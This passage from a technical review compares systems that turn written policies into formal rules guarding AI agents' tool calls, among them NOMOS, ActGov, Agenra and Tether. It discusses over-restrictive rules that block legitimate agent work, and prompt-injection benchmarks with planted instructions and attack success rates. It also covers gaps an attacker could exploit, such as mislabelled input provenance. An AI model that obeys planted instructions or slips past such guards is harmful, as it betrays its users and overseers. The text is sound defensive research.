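On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as the stronger result, but the block rate doesn't measure whether the refusals were correct, so a single rule that forbids all writing would score 100% in every row.

The refusals may all be correct under the policy as written. The policy requires confirmation before every write, so if no user in the recordings ever confirms anything, every write is a violation. In that case, the figures mainly reflect the missing confirmations and are weak evidence of how the rules would work for a careful agent with a real user.

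Some refusals may also be mistakes. In the third row, the agents broke none of the 23 hand-coded rules, yet the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that included a write. Hong and colleagues' tools have their own way of asking the user to confirm, but the Cedar rules rely on code that looks for a confirmation in the user's latest message. That code may have missed some confirmations. The published counts are not enough to tell whether these refusals were mistakes.

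Two of the paper's statements also conflict with its own figures. Mondl and colleagues say the rules cannot block a run that contains no write, but the rules blocked 94 such runs in the second row, perhaps because some also restrict reading. They also say their block rate is consistently higher than the violation rate Hong and colleagues found, but with raw requests it is lower, at 30.3% against 39.0% on ordinary tasks and 72.0% against 78.0% on adversarial ones. If both studies used the same 300 ordinary runs, the Cedar rules let through at least 26 that broke a hand-coded rule.

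The researchers did not measure whether agents could still complete their tasks, but they warn that if rules are too narrow, developers may switch the protection off entirely.

### When a text and its rules agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a criterion for a correct translation. Let *N*(*s*, *a*) be the decision that the written text gives for action *a* in state *s*, and let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the decision that the formal rules give. The translation is correct if

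*N*(*s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*, *a*)

for every action and every state that the system can reach. The paper calls this mutual entailment. The state has to include earlier events, since an approval five minutes ago can change the right answer.

A rule can pass checks for schema errors and contradictions and still not match the text it was drafted from. Suppose the workshop's text bars suspended members from booking machines, but a model drafts a rule that bars active members instead. The rule passes because its names all exist, its condition is satisfiable and it conflicts with no other rule.

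No program can check the criterion directly, because *N* often has no definite value. It is unclear, for example, whether an approval 40 minutes old was given "recently". Any procedure that judges whether a text and a set of rules agree is therefore probabilistic. The paper describes three open problems in improving agreement. The first is for people to define the concepts that the text leaves undefined, such as which data is sensitive. The second is to find restricted forms of text and rules that can be compared reliably. The third is to establish a limit on how far a translation method's rules can diverge from the text.

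A solver and a model-based critic check different things. The solver can prove a property of the rules, for example that no refund over $500 goes through without an approval. But somebody has to state the property, and the solver doesn't receive the original sentence. The critic receives both the sentence and the rule, so it can detect that "more than three" has become "at least three". Its verdict is an estimate, though, and Mondl and colleagues do not report how often their critic misses an error or flags a correct rule. Their generator and critic are both Gemini models, so they may misinterpret a sentence in the same way.

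Even full agreement would only make *E* match the text. If the housing association had written "staff may read the minutes", a perfect translation would still expose the pay committee's minutes.

### Four other references to check against

Other researchers compare rules with something more exact than a text. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses the definitions of the agent's tools and recordings of earlier runs. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks rules against security requirements stated in advance. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) compares an edited policy with its previous version. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets users state properties and prove that a policy has them.

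| System | What it checks before deployment | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | whether each rule can work, and how often it would have refused calls in successful runs | tool definitions and recorded runs |
| ActGov | whether any possible case breaks a security requirement | requirements stated in advance |
| Agenra | whether an edited policy still allows every series of calls that the old one allowed | the previous policy |
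| Tether | whether a policy keeps certain properties over any series of actions | properties that the user states |

### Rules that block their own precondition

NOMOS translates written policies for customer service agents into rules. For each clause, a language model chooses from a fixed list of conditions that people prepared. It does this five times, and a program keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts.

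Before that vote, the program tests whether each candidate rule can work. In a simulated shop, the clause "authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log users in. The rule named only real tools and contradicted no other rule, but every conversation would have stalled at login. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

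For an airline, 29 of 79 candidates had faults of this general kind, and for the shop 7 of 53 did. The same rule can appear in all five attempts, so these shares are not error rates for distinct rules. After the program merged duplicates and dropped the failures, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop.

A rule can pass these tests and still have the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy said that the agent should always check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they made sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule on recordings of an agent that had run without any rules. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also controlled calls to restore a customer's line, and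 it would have refused none of those 44 calls.

This screen comes closer than a block rate to separating correct refusals from mistaken ones, because it looks at calls from successful runs. It is still rough, because a successful run can contain a call that broke the policy, and the program flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool in those runs. It did not flag one rule that refused 83.3% of the calls to a rarely used tool.

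Yu and colleagues also measured the rules' effect on live agents. In the airline simulation, the share of changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In the shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, so the reduction did not come from blocking useful work.

The outcome was worse in a simulated workplace chat from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data contains planted instructions. One rule there did nothing because it referred to an input that its tool did not have. The program replaced the rule's condition with a broader one that worked. The agent then carried out none of the 105 attacks, down from 15, but it completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%.

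### What a solver's approval leaves open

ActGov describes each tool call with a fixed set of fields, such as whether the task allows the tool and whether an input came from an untrusted source. A language model drafts rules about these fields. As in Zelkova, a solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a combination of field values that the rules allow but a security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. ActGov puts a policy into use only when the solver finds no more counterexamples.

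The proof covers the fields but not how they get their values. A language model fills in some of them while the agent is working, including the one that records where an input came from. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's own, the engine correctly applies a proven rule to false information.

The proof also doesn't show whether the agent can still do its job. Zhang and colleagues tested several policies on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which agents often have to act on information from outside sources while ignoring planted instructions. They used DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent in every test.

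| Origin of the rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.5, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, without human review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Two other models, without human review | 31.7% and 28.3% | 0.7% and 0.4% |
| Rules developed on AgentDojo's tasks | 10.0% | 0.0% |

ActGov required every policy in the table to pass the solver's check, so the check could not distinguish policies that let the agent finish 60% of its tasks from policies that let it finish 10%. The rows differ in human review, but GPT-5.5 also had twice as many rounds of revision and more training examples than the other generators.

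Zhang and colleagues describe the result on unfamiliar tasks as "absolute safety", with a severe loss of usefulness. By block rate, the 10% policy would have looked like the best.

### Editing a policy whose permissions run out

Agenra deals with permissions that an agent can use only a limited number of times. In ordinary access control, a broader allow rule can only add to what the engine allows. That is no longer true when permissions run out. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the engine uses the first permission on the list that fits. Somebody then extends the first permission to cover either file:

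| Calls | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| delete A, then B | allow both | allow A, refuse B |
| delete B, then A | allow both | allow both |
| delete A twice | refuse the second | allow both |

After the edit, deleting A uses up the broader permission, so nothing is left for B. The edit blocks one legitimate series of calls and allows one the author never wanted.

Agenra looks for a proof that the new policy allows every series of calls that the old one did. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 edits they wrote themselves. Agenra certified all 21 edits that preserved the old series and none of the 30 that did not. A certified edit can still be unsafe, because it may also allow new calls. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves everything the agent could do before but also lets it send the report twice.

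The previous policy can also be wrong. In Shivakumar and colleagues' main example, an agent may send Alice the public parts of a private report. Their first policy checked only that the content was public, so the agent could also send her unrelated public text. They added a rule that the content must come from the tool that removes private details. The agent could still run that tool on a stranger's document and send the result, so they needed a third rule about the tool's input. The researchers point out that the engine cannot infer such requirements from the author's intent.

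### Proving properties of a policy for shell commands

Tether applies to coding agents, whose commands can do far more than is clear from their text. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records what the command reads, writes and sends, and then applies the policy. If the policy doesn't allow the command, Tether discards the changes.

Tether also tracks where sensitive data goes. It lets an agent upload `report.txt` while the file contains only public information. If the agent then copies a confidential list of servers into that file, Tether blocks the same upload command. A rule that matches the text of commands would treat the two uploads alike.

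Users write the policy in a language built on Lean, the proof language that Cedar's developers also use. They can state a property, such as "the agent never reads secret data," and prove that it holds for any series of actions. The proof assumes that Tether correctly recognizes what each command did. Sistla and colleagues test this assumption by generating scripts with known effects and comparing the results.

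The evaluation applied a single policy to two collections of software tasks, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs in total. Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. Unlike a block rate, these figures separate attacks from harmless runs, so a policy that refused everything would score badly on the harmless runs.

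Tether does not cover attacks that break no data-flow rule, or commands that interact with systems it cannot trace, such as databases. It also does not translate ordinary language into policy, so users have to write the policy themselves, which Sistla and colleagues call tedious and error-prone.
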